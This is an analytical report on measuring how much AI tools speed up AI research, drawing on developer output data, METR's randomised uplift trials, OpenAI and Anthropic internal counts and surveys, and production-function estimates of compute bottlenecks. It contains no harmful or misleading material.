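Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked output from lines of code to finished software. They used public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools. They matched each of more than 100,000 developers who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. The earlier date makes it less likely that the comparison group was using the same tools.

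After developers had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work independently, their output compared with the matched group was:

| What the researchers counted | Multiple of output without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The large increase in code led to only 30% more releases, which are packaged versions of a program for people to use. The pattern was the same for agents that work alongside a developer when they were counted separately, with 741% more lines of code, 65% more pull requests and 20% more releases.

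Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing and making design decisions:

gain at the next stage = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

A is the gain at the earlier stage, and θ is how strongly the next stage depends on it. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra code can replace human effort. σ is estimated at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, doubling the code raises output at the next stage by 21%, and an unlimited supply raises it by only 26%, because there are still too few people to review the code and decide what to do with it.

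The 30% may understate the gain, because a release with ten new features counts the same as a release with one. But the researchers also found that total use of new apps from four app stores had not risen, even though developers were publishing more of them. The new apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them.

An AI company doesn't release a product at the end of each research project, so the nearest equivalent would be a finding that changes what it does next or an improvement that goes into its main model. A company that reports producing eight times as much code should therefore also report how many such findings and improvements it made before and after the increase.

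### Agent work at OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI published counts of agent activity across its research organisation. OpenAI calls everyone in that organisation a "researcher", including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days (24.8 hours) for every human workday. Before June, they had worked fewer total hours than people. An hour of agent time is not equivalent to an hour of a person's, so AI's 76% share of the working hours (3.1 ÷ 4.1) does not measure its share of the work. An agent may write a program in minutes that would take a person all day, or spend hours on an approach that fails. Dividing a task among four agents can also increase the total hours without producing a better result.

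The median researcher was using over $600 a day of inference (the processing needed to run the models), at the prices outside customers pay. At the start of the year, the median researcher had used agents only modestly. One researcher in ten used more than $7,000 a day, so a small group of heavy users may account for much of the 3.1 workdays. Spending rises as people rely more on agents, but it also rises when agents are wasteful.

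Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August. The company notes that its supply of compute had also grown, so agents may not account for all of the increase. A count of experiments also treats a small test the same as a major one. That same month, security restrictions cut the compute going to one kind of training for OpenAI's most advanced models by 59% in a week, and much of it moved to work on other models. The number of experiments could therefore rise even while some of the most important work slowed down.

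OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using Epoch AI's six categories. In January, agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they were doing more of every type, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring experiments, but high-level planning was still a very small share of their output. OpenAI measured output in tokens, which understates planning relative to coding because a program can take thousands of tokens and advice to drop a project only a sentence. The small share fits OpenAI's statement that people still set priorities, but it doesn't measure how much agents influence those priorities.

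Spending and token counts can't establish that agents are doing work people used to do, but changes in how people behave provide some independent evidence of it. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of OpenAI's main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has taken over the questions. Attendance has also fallen at sessions that several teams held to help colleagues with their experiments, and one team has stopped its sessions to focus on other improvements.

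### Success rates and the choice of tasks

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks that researchers gave them. From January to July, success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty, measured by how long a person would need. However, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours still involved at least one human intervention.

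These rates also depend on which tasks people delegate. Suppose a team has 100 tasks of 4 to 8 hours, and an agent could complete 40 of them. The researchers cautiously delegate 50, including 35 that the agent can do, so its success rate is 70%. When a better model arrives, they delegate 90 tasks, and it completes 58. The success rate falls to 64%, although the agent completes far more work. The rate can also rise without any improvement in the model if researchers get better at recognising what an agent can do.

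Sorting tasks by length doesn't solve this problem, since two six-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If agents fail more often on those, the published rates are too high.

Anthropic defines success more strictly than OpenAI, which counts tasks as successful even when a person had to step in, so the two companies' rates can't be compared directly. At Anthropic, a Claude judge counts a session as successful only if the agent clearly completed the user's tasks without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Staff choose these tasks too, and the judge comes from the same model family as the agent.

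### The "research intern" claim

OpenAI bases its claim to have an automated "research intern" on its own measurements. Frequent intervention doesn't contradict the claim, because the intern works under human direction by definition. But the definition includes tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while the intervention figure covers tasks of one working day at most. The definition also sets no minimum success rate, so outsiders can't tell how reliable a system has to be to qualify.

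Fortune (2026) called the post an unusually detailed picture of automation inside a leading company. OpenAI acknowledges that the counts cover most but not all agent use, and that the link between the amount of code and research progress is uncertain. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks. OpenAI thinks success rates could be more useful than counts of code, but finds them hard to develop and validate. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

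### A second figure for each count

The share of code AI writes is most informative alongside the share of changes a person reviews. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured both in public AI projects from 224 organisations. By the end of the study, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI use, which is a minimum because AI code often leaves no trace. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such traces. The rate for AI pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific developers may account for it. The review rate for "fleet operators", apparently developers who run many agents, fell below 30%. It was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so AI can explain only part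 of the difference from other developers.

The other counts also need a second figure. Even with one, they don't measure uplift, which requires estimating what the same researchers would have produced without AI.

| Count | What it is good for | Figure to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of merged code | How far the writing of code has passed to AI | Share of changes that a person reviewed |
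| Lines of code per engineer | When working habits changed | Improvements that went into a product or model |
| Pull requests per developer | Changes in one team's output | Share later reversed, and share that people reviewed |
| Agent hours per human workday | How much agent activity people supervise | Share of those hours that led to work people used |
| Inference spending | What automation costs and who uses it most | Spending per completed task |
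| Experiments per person | How quickly researchers can test ideas | Compute per experiment |
| Agent output by type of work | Which kinds of work people delegate | Who made the main decisions in each type |
| Success rate by task length | How reliable agents are on delegated work | Share needing intervention, and share of all such tasks delegated |

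## Measuring how much faster researchers work with AI

Uplift is a researcher's output with AI divided by what the same researcher would have produced without it. No one can observe both outputs for the same week, so every uplift figure relies on an experiment or on someone's guess about the output without AI. The figure also depends on the definition of output, because AI changes which tasks people choose to do.

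### Versions of uplift

If AI halves the time that every task takes and people keep doing the same tasks, they get twice as much done and every definition gives an uplift of 2. The definitions diverge when AI speeds up some tasks more than others. METR (2026) distinguishes three measures:

- **Uplift on old tasks** is the time people's pre-AI tasks took without AI, divided by the time the same tasks take with it.
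- **Uplift on new tasks** is the time people's present tasks would take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
- **Uplift in value** is the value of what people produce with AI, divided by the value of what they would produce without it, when they can choose different tasks in each case.

In one of METR's examples, a software engineer spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents, which take one hour each, and half on pull requests, which take five. AI cuts the time for a pull request to one hour. If the engineer still splits the day equally, daily output rises from 4 documents and 0.8 pull requests to 4 of each. The old day's work would take 4.8 hours with AI instead of 8, so uplift on old tasks is 1.67. The new day's work would take 24 hours without AI instead of 8, so uplift on new tasks is 3. If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times pull requests,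 uplift in value is 2.24. Uplift in value falls between the other two as long as people divide their time sensibly and know how much AI helps with each task.

The gap can be much wider. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a data dashboard in one hour. Building it by hand would have taken 40 hours, so without AI they would never have built it. AI doesn't help with the other 39 hours of the week's work. Uplift on old tasks is 1, while uplift on new tasks is (39 + 40) ÷ 40, or almost 2. If the dashboard is worth as much as two hours of ordinary work, uplift in value is 41 ÷ 40, or about 1.03. METR calls such jobs "Cadillac tasks". The researcher could truthfully say that this week's work would have taken almost twice as long without AI, even though the project gained little.

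Uplift can also be expressed as an equivalent change in staff. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines "serial labor acceleration" as how many times faster everyone would have to work without AI for the company to be equally well off. "Parallel labor acceleration" is the multiple of its current staff that the company would need instead. The second number is usually larger because extra people have to coordinate and some work is hard to divide.

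### METR's 2025 trial

The best-known experiment on uplift is a randomised trial by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict quality standards. The trial had four steps:

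1. Each developer listed real jobs that their project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature.
2. The developer forecast how long each job would take with and without AI.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI for that job.
4. The developer did the work, sent it for the project's normal review, made any changes the reviewer wanted and reported the time spent.

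The developers listed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Because they defined the tasks before the coin flip, they couldn't make AI look better by splitting a job into smaller pieces or writing longer code. When they could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The result was calculated as:

change in time = average time with AI ÷ average time without AI − 1

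| Source of the figure | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, an uplift of 0.84 (1 ÷ 1.19), with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including some specific to this setting. The developers knew their code very well, which left less for AI to add, and only 44% of them had used Cursor before.

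The 19% slowdown was measured with models from early 2025. Agents can now finish some tasks that take a person days, so the figure does not describe current tools. The trial is still useful evidence about self-reports. The developers had just done the work, yet they thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. Their estimate implies an uplift of 1.25, about 1.5 times the measured uplift.

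### The 2026 follow-up

To test newer tools, METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025. It covered 57 developers, including 10 from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). These estimates correspond to uplifts of about 1.22 and 1.04, and both intervals include no effect.

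METR considers these figures unreliable because the developers and tasks that gain most from AI were the most likely to be missing. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

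A trial can underestimate uplift if developers leave out the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI, and AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. AI cuts the total time from 40 hours to 29.6, an uplift of 1.35. If the developer leaves out the last two tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI, the trial finds an uplift of 1.11.

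Other problems arose after the tasks were assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks that they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they couldn't say how long a single task had taken. Some also documented or tested their code better in one condition than in the other, and comparing times doesn't measure that difference.

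METR thinks the true speedup was probably higher than the raw results suggest. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but the trial gives little idea of how much.

### Anthropic's staff surveys

Surveying staff costs a company far less than running a trial. In August 2025, Anthropic asked employees in its *Claude at Work Survey* how Claude affected their productivity, with answers such as getting 20–40% more done in the same time. The 132 engineers and researchers who responded reported a gain of about 50%, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*. They also said that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not otherwise have happened, so the 50% may include many tasks they took on only because Claude made them easier.

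The figure that drew the most attention came from a March 2026 poll about Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model. Anthropic reports that the median respondent, among 130 from its research teams, estimated producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic asked them how much more they had produced in the past week than they would have without any model. It told them to count only core projects that their team would have done anyway, and that a quick estimate was fine. It published this wording the next month in the *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026), a document about that model's abilities and risks.

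Asking only about work that would have happened anyway was a sensible way to exclude Cadillac tasks, though respondents may not have applied the rule carefully. The sample is a bigger weakness, because Anthropic ran the poll on its company Slack and anyone interested could answer. Anthropic also asked people who had not made meaningful use of Mythos Preview to skip the question, which left out those who had found little use for the model.

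The answer options were 1, 1.25, 1.5, 2, 3, 5, 10 and at least 20 times, so nobody could choose 4. A median of 4 is possible only if the two middle answers were 3 and 5. The system cards instead describe the fourfold figure as a geometric mean, an average that gives less weight to very high answers. Either way, many respondents must have chosen 3 or 5, and a small shift between those two options could have changed the headline figure.

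Anthropic used the poll when judging whether Mythos Preview could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. In the model's system card, Anthropic said the fourfold figure was consistent with its experience but implied less than a doubling of the pace of progress, which it thought would take roughly ten times as much uplift. It also reported that employees had claimed several times that the model had independently produced a major research result. On checking, Anthropic found that each contribution was real, but smaller than first thought or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

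A separate survey asked 18 employees whether the model could do the job of an entry-level researcher or engineer. About 13 thought it could already manage a day's work on its own, but only one thought it could replace an entry-level employee. Four more gave it at least an even chance of doing so after three months of improvements to the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with an earlier model.

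In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR noted that those earlier discussions could have biased the results, because after a similar survey of 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had followed up only with the five whose answers implied a higher risk. The lowest probability anyone could give was "<50%", so an employee who thought replacement almost impossible gave the same answer as one who put it at 49%. METR had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations, which gave it no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

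### How far to trust the answers

Redwood Research objected that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what the fourfold claim meant. Redwood thought a fourfold serial labour acceleration very unlikely and guessed, with low confidence, that the figure was about 1.55 for the company as a whole and 1.75 for research engineering. It asked Anthropic to publish the question behind the claim and say how long people had spent answering it. The Opus 4.7 system card later gave the question's wording.

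The fourfold figure and the 1.55 partly measure different things, since the poll covers output on core projects and Redwood's guess covers all of an employee's work. Errors in self-reports probably explain some of the gap too. If Anthropic's staff overstated their uplift by a factor of 1.5, as developers did in the 2025 trial, the true figure would be about 2.7. For it to be 1.55, they would need to have overstated their uplift by a factor of 2.6. The 2025 error came from 16 people using unfamiliar tools, so there is no good reason to use it as a fixed correction. Kwa (2026) estimated an uplift above 2 from the growth in Anthropic's code, but he assumes that each line is as valuable as before, and other METR staff disagree with him.

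METR (2026) found that workers' estimates of how much AI helps them depend heavily on how the question is worded. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The median estimate of how much faster AI made their tasks was 3 times. On three questions about how much AI increased the value of their work, the median estimates were between 1.4 and 2 times. For one of these questions, respondents estimated how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

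Some of those answers were also too high. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported a tenfold gain or more on at least two of the value questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample may not be representative.

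Surveys are still worth running because they are cheap, can cover models that outsiders can't use, and include tasks that people refuse to do without AI. Repeating the same question can show a trend even if everyone exaggerates, as long as they exaggerate by about the same amount each time. METR's respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. Asking the same people again then would test that forecast.

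To improve surveys, METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or people who study productivity instead of relying on employees' views of their own work. Redwood would rather hear from employees who have thought carefully about the definitions than from a representative sample, and would like an outside organisation to run the survey.

### A better trial

A company that wanted a more reliable figure could run a trial inside its research teams. The design below keeps the random assignment of METR's trials and tries to fix what went wrong in the second one:

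1. **Agree on the tasks.** Managers take the tasks from the team's existing plans, so participants can't hold back the ones that suit AI. They also record how valuable each task is.
2. **Assign at random.** Software pairs tasks of similar type and length, then randomly chooses one of each pair for work without AI. Unfinished tasks stay in the results.
3. **Measure the time.** Software records the hours people spend on each task, including instructing agents and checking their output. It also records any time when agents are working on several tasks at once.
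4. **Rate the quality blind.** Two colleagues judge each result without knowing whether AI helped.
5. **Separate the results.** The company reports coding, experiment design, analysis and writing on their own, because a large gain in coding could hide a loss elsewhere.

The result would be easier to interpret if half the tasks came from a list made before AI tools arrived and half from current plans. The old tasks would give a lower estimate of uplift in value than the current ones.

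Measuring uplift becomes more expensive as AI helps more, because some tasks have to be done without it. The 2025 trial involved about 490 hours of work, or $74,000 at $150 an hour. Halving the width of its confidence interval would take roughly four times as many tasks, or about 1,000. Suppose each takes two hours with AI and the company does half of them without it. If the true uplift is 1.5, the tasks without AI take three hours each, which adds 500 hours of work, or $75,000. If the uplift is 4, they take eight hours each, which adds 3,000 hours, or $450,000.

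Blind ratings would add another $75,000 if two reviewers each spent 15 minutes on every task. Getting equally precise results for each of four types of work would cost about four times as much in total. A leading AI company could afford this, but its managers may be more reluctant to delay important projects than to spend the money.

People may still refuse to take part, even for high pay. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, which might be easier to tolerate. A trial could also compare the newest model with last year's instead of with no AI. Fewer people would object, but the trial would measure only the gain from the newer model.

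Blind rating is imperfect because reviewers may recognise AI's style. A trial of two-hour tasks can't measure how AI affects a project that lasts six months, or whether researchers choose better projects when experiments take less work. If each task has to belong to one person, the trial would leave out research that agents do on their own. It would also miss delays that appear only when a whole team speeds up and its reviewers can't keep pace.

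## Calculating faster AI progress from faster researchers

An uplift figure measures the increase in researchers' output. Estimating how much that increase speeds up AI progress requires a further calculation, because research also needs compute.

Economists make such calculations with a production function, a formula for how much a process produces from given amounts of each input. It shows how output changes when one input increases and the others stay the same. Calculating how much AI-written code speeds up AI progress takes two production functions. The first calculates researchers' output from code and their other work, and the second calculates AI progress from that output and compute.

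### From more code to more research

Kwa estimated researchers' uplift from the eightfold increase in merged code that Anthropic reports. His note for METR starts with the most common production function, known as Cobb-Douglas:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Other work includes thinking, writing, running experiments and talking to colleagues. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 8^β. That is 2 if researchers spent a third of their time coding, and 2.83 if they spent half. Kwa uses a half, roughly the median answer of the people he asked. He also assumes that AI does nothing for other work. If it sped that up by a factor of 1.3, his estimate would rise to 3.22.

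Amdahl's law would cap the gain at a factor of 2 for someone who spends half their time coding, because it keeps the mix of work fixed. Cobb-Douglas has no such cap, because extra code can make up for some of the other work. For example, a researcher can test twenty variants instead of thinking hard about which two to try.

How far code can make up for other work is uncertain, so Kwa also uses a more general formula, in which the elasticity of substitution (σ) can take any value:

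uplift = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here g is how many times as much code a researcher writes per hour of coding. Anthropic hasn't published g, but the formula ties it to the eightfold increase, which equals g^σ ÷ uplift^(σ−1). With β at a half, Kwa gets:

| σ | Coding speed-up (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
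| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes from row to row. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers move their time elsewhere once coding is fast, so total code could have risen eightfold only if coding had become very fast. The uplift is stable partly by coincidence, because the effect of σ nearly cancels out when code increases by a factor close to 7.4. The share of time spent coding matters much more. With β at a third, the same formula gives between 1.91 and 2.00 for any σ from 0.5 to 2.

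Kwa also uses the table to argue against low values of σ, because he finds it implausible that Anthropic's researchers spend only 3.5% of their time coding. The argument assumes that the researchers divide their time sensibly. Someone who is sure that code can't replace thinking could instead conclude that they are writing more code than is useful.

### If the new code is worth less

All these estimates assume that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. Kwa names three ways this assumption could fail: AI may use more lines to do the same thing, people may ask for code they barely need, and people may code more than they should because it has become fun.

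METR's 2025 trial provides some evidence on wordiness, as ten developers wrote about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing the eightfold rise in code per person by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise, and the square root of 4.4 gives an uplift of 2.1. Kwa also tried a version in which AI speeds up routine code far more than code where mistakes have serious consequences. This version gives an uplift of 2.33 to 2.66, or 1.84 to 2.08 after the same correction for wordiness. He doubts that wordiness explains much of the recent growth, because code per person rose from 2.5 to 8 times the old level in two quarters, and AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period.

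Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5. His METR colleague Nate Rush is more sceptical. He thinks that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times than to 8. The formula then gives an uplift of 1.58 if β is a half and 1.36 if β is a third. The first figure is close to Redwood Research's guess of 1.55. Anthropic could narrow this range by having people remove unneeded lines from samples of old and new code and judge what is left.

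### Adding compute

The second production function has the same form, with labour standing for everything researchers get done with AI's help:

research progress = labour^a × compute^(1−a)

The exponent a is the weight of labour. If labour and compute have equal weights, quadrupling labour while compute stays the same gives 4^0.5 × 1^0.5 = 2, so progress is twice as fast.

The answer is lower if labour can't easily replace compute. With equal weights, the formula that Demirer and colleagues used for code and human effort becomes:

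research progress = [0.5 × labour^ρ + 0.5 × compute^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ is again (σ − 1)/σ

If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, and fourfold labour gives:

[0.5 × 1/4 + 0.5 × 1]^(−1) = 1 ÷ (0.125 + 0.5) = 1.6

As labour grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the result approaches 1 ÷ 0.5, which is 2. No amount of labour can do better, because researchers with endless ideas would still be waiting for their experiments to run. The same steps give the other entries in this table:

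| Labour uplift | Progress if σ = 1 | Progress if σ = 0.7 | Progress if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.38 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.81 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 2.41 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 3.72 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 5.04 | 2.00 |

The value of σ makes almost no difference at an uplift of 2, which is within the range people now debate. It becomes decisive when AI multiplies labour a hundredfold, so the dispute over whether compute is a bottleneck is mostly about the future.

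In practice, compute grows. Kwa estimates that it triples each year, which by itself multiplies research effort by about 1.6 a year if compute has a weight of 0.45.

### How much uplift would double the pace

Estimates of the labour uplift needed to double the pace run from 3.5 to about 40. Kwa gives the lowest. The others come from Redwood Research, which estimates about 5 itself, attributes 8 to a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and infers 40 from a statement by Anthropic. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, progress doubles when uplift^a = 2, so each estimate implies a weight for labour of ln 2 ÷ ln(uplift needed):

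| Estimate | Uplift needed | Implied labour weight |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa | 3.5 | 0.55 |
| Redwood Research | 5 | 0.43 |
| AI Futures Project, as Redwood reads it | 8 | 0.33 |
| Anthropic, as Redwood reads it | 40 | 0.19 |

Kwa and Redwood use the same labour weight, 0.55, which Kwa took from Redwood. Their results differ because Kwa asks what would double the pace of AI R&D, while Redwood asks what would double the pace of AI progress as a whole. Redwood attributes about a third of that progress to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. Doubling overall progress therefore requires R&D to go 2.5 times as fast (2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2), which takes an uplift of 2.5^(1/0.55), or 5.3. If the estimates of 8 and 40 also refer to AI progress as a whole, with the same split, the labour weights they imply rise to 0.44 and 0.25.

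The estimates also use different kinds of uplift. Kwa and Redwood both mean serial uplift, as if everyone at the company did everything faster, and Redwood reads the AI Futures Project's model the same way. Anthropic's statement refers more loosely to the fourfold gain its staff reported. Redwood multiplied that gain by ten to get 40, because Anthropic thought a doubling would take roughly ten times as much uplift. If the true uplift was 1.55 and staff kept exaggerating by the same factor, a survey result of 40 would correspond to a true uplift of about 15. Anthropic's labour weight would then be 0.33, after allowing for training runs, compared with 0.44 for the AI Futures Project and 0.55 for Redwood. Much of the apparent disagreement is therefore about definitions, but outsiders can't tell how much real disagreement is left because Anthropic hasn't published its calculation.

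Redwood is unsure of the weight and finds anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Doubling AI progress would require an uplift of 21 if the weight is 0.3, or 3.7 if it is 0.7.

These differences would matter less if uplift kept growing quickly. One forecaster at the AI Futures Project estimates that coding uplift is now 2 and expects the part above 1 to double every five months. Uplift would then pass 3.5 after about 7 months, 8 after 14 and 40 after 26. This projection is generous because it covers only coding and rests partly on Anthropic's surveys of its staff.

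### Evidence on whether labour can replace compute

Both sides have plausible arguments. Researchers with more time can design better experiments and so get the same result with less compute, as Claude Opus 5.5 did on TasteVal. But those experiments were small, and a company eventually has to test an idea at a scale close to that of its main model.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle the matter from what companies bought. If compute can easily replace labour, a company should buy far more compute per employee when compute becomes cheap relative to wages. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 and estimated σ from this relationship:

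ln(research compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

The estimate of σ was 2.58, which means labour and compute are easy substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then measured compute by the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of a leading model, and estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

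The two results differ because compute got cheaper while near-frontier experiments got more expensive, as leading models grew so fast. Meanwhile, companies spent a smaller share of their money on wages. Buying relatively more compute as it got cheaper suggests that it can replace labour, but spending relatively more on experiments as they got more expensive suggests that companies can't do without them. Which result to believe depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the models, which the spending data don't show.

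The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption implies that the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run never changes. It could also distort both estimates if the true ratio changed over time, though not if it was wrong by the same factor every year. With a different way of pricing compute, the higher estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is too close to 1 to tell whether labour and compute are substitutes.

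Erdil and Barnett, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they used one from American manufacturing, where σ between labour and capital is about 0.7. With equal weights, that would cap progress at about five times its present pace. They call the evidence low-quality and accept that σ could be 1 or more in AI research. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an essay with a similar title to Whitfill and Wu's paper, gives a range of estimates from the wider economy that corresponds to σ between 0.45 and 0.87. With the same weights, the cap would be between about 2 and 100 times the present pace.

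More years of the same data would probably not help much. Staff, compute and model size have all grown together, so their effects are hard to separate, and no company has increased its labour a hundredfold while keeping compute fixed. The data also cover only human labour, and AI labour may combine with compute differently.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the 2025 findings inconclusive and proposes experiments instead. A company could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute or, to save money, vary only the AI labour. Asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both would be cheaper still.

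A company's accounts also provide evidence about the weight of labour. If an extra dollar spent on researchers produced more progress than one spent on compute, a sensible company would move money to researchers until the two were equal. For small changes, the weight of labour therefore equals its share of research spending. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of training models. At that weight, doubling the pace of R&D would take an uplift of 8. However, the estimate covers the cost of particular models, not all research. Spending is also changing fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

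### Whether the acceleration could sustain itself

Faster research produces better models, which could speed up research again. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong this feedback loop would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or compute. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score.

Research effort and the efficiency of training methods have both roughly tripled each year, so the calculation assumes that 1% more effort eventually brings 1% more efficiency. In Epoch AI's data, a 1% gain in efficiency corresponds to about 0.065 ECI points. For the feedback loop to sustain itself, each ECI point must therefore raise research effort by at least 15% (1 ÷ 0.065 ≈ 15).

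Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave researchers little or no measurable uplift. If uplift has since reached a factor of 4, it has grown by about 9% per point (4^(1/16) = 1.09), well below 15%. Even 9% is probably too high, because staff may exaggerate and labour is only one part of research effort. With a labour weight of 0.55, the figure would be about 5%. But this is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been growing.

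### From an automation share to a pace

The same automation share can more than triple the pace of progress or barely change it, depending on how fast AI does the work and how much weight labour has in R&D. Suppose AI takes over 90% of research labour, measured by the hours people spent before AI, and the mix of tasks stays fixed. If AI does that work in no time, labour uplift is 10, and R&D goes 3.5 times as fast with a labour weight of 0.55 or 1.5 times as fast with a weight of 0.19. If AI only doubles the speed of that work, labour uplift is 1.8, and R&D goes 1.4 and 1.1 times as fast with the same two weights, respectively.

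*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of improvement behind this range. AI can learn to do tasks that only people could do before, or it can do its existing tasks with less compute. An automation share rises only with the first kind. That kind matters so much because the tasks left to people limit overall progress. The economists Jones and Tonetti, who study the whole economy, call such tasks "weak links".

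A low share of automated work doesn't rule out fast progress either. Anthropic's index found no fully autonomous work in August 2026. But if AI helped everyone at a company work four times as fast, R&D would go 2.1 times as fast, assuming a labour weight of 0.55. METR criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, saying its argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

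An automation share is more informative about what still limits research. While people still do part of the work and nothing can replace that part, Amdahl's law limits labour uplift. At 100% automation, that limit disappears, but compute still limits progress. If labour and compute have equal weights and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 0.5, a company that had automated all its research could still at most double its pace until it got more chips.

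## Checking whether AI progress has sped up, and why

A formula can predict how much AI progress should speed up if researchers get more done. Finding the actual speedup requires measuring models' performance over several years, looking for a change in pace and working out what caused it. Identifying the cause is hardest, because AI help arrived alongside more staff, more compute and new training methods.

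### Two measures of pace

A single benchmark rarely lasts long enough to show a trend, because early models fail nearly all of it or later ones pass nearly all of it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers a longer period because it draws on many benchmarks. A statistical procedure gives each model an ability and each test a difficulty, choosing the values that best explain all the results together. Models that have taken both an easy test and a hard one link the two. For a mathematics index scaled to match the ECI, Epoch AI uses this formula:

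chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

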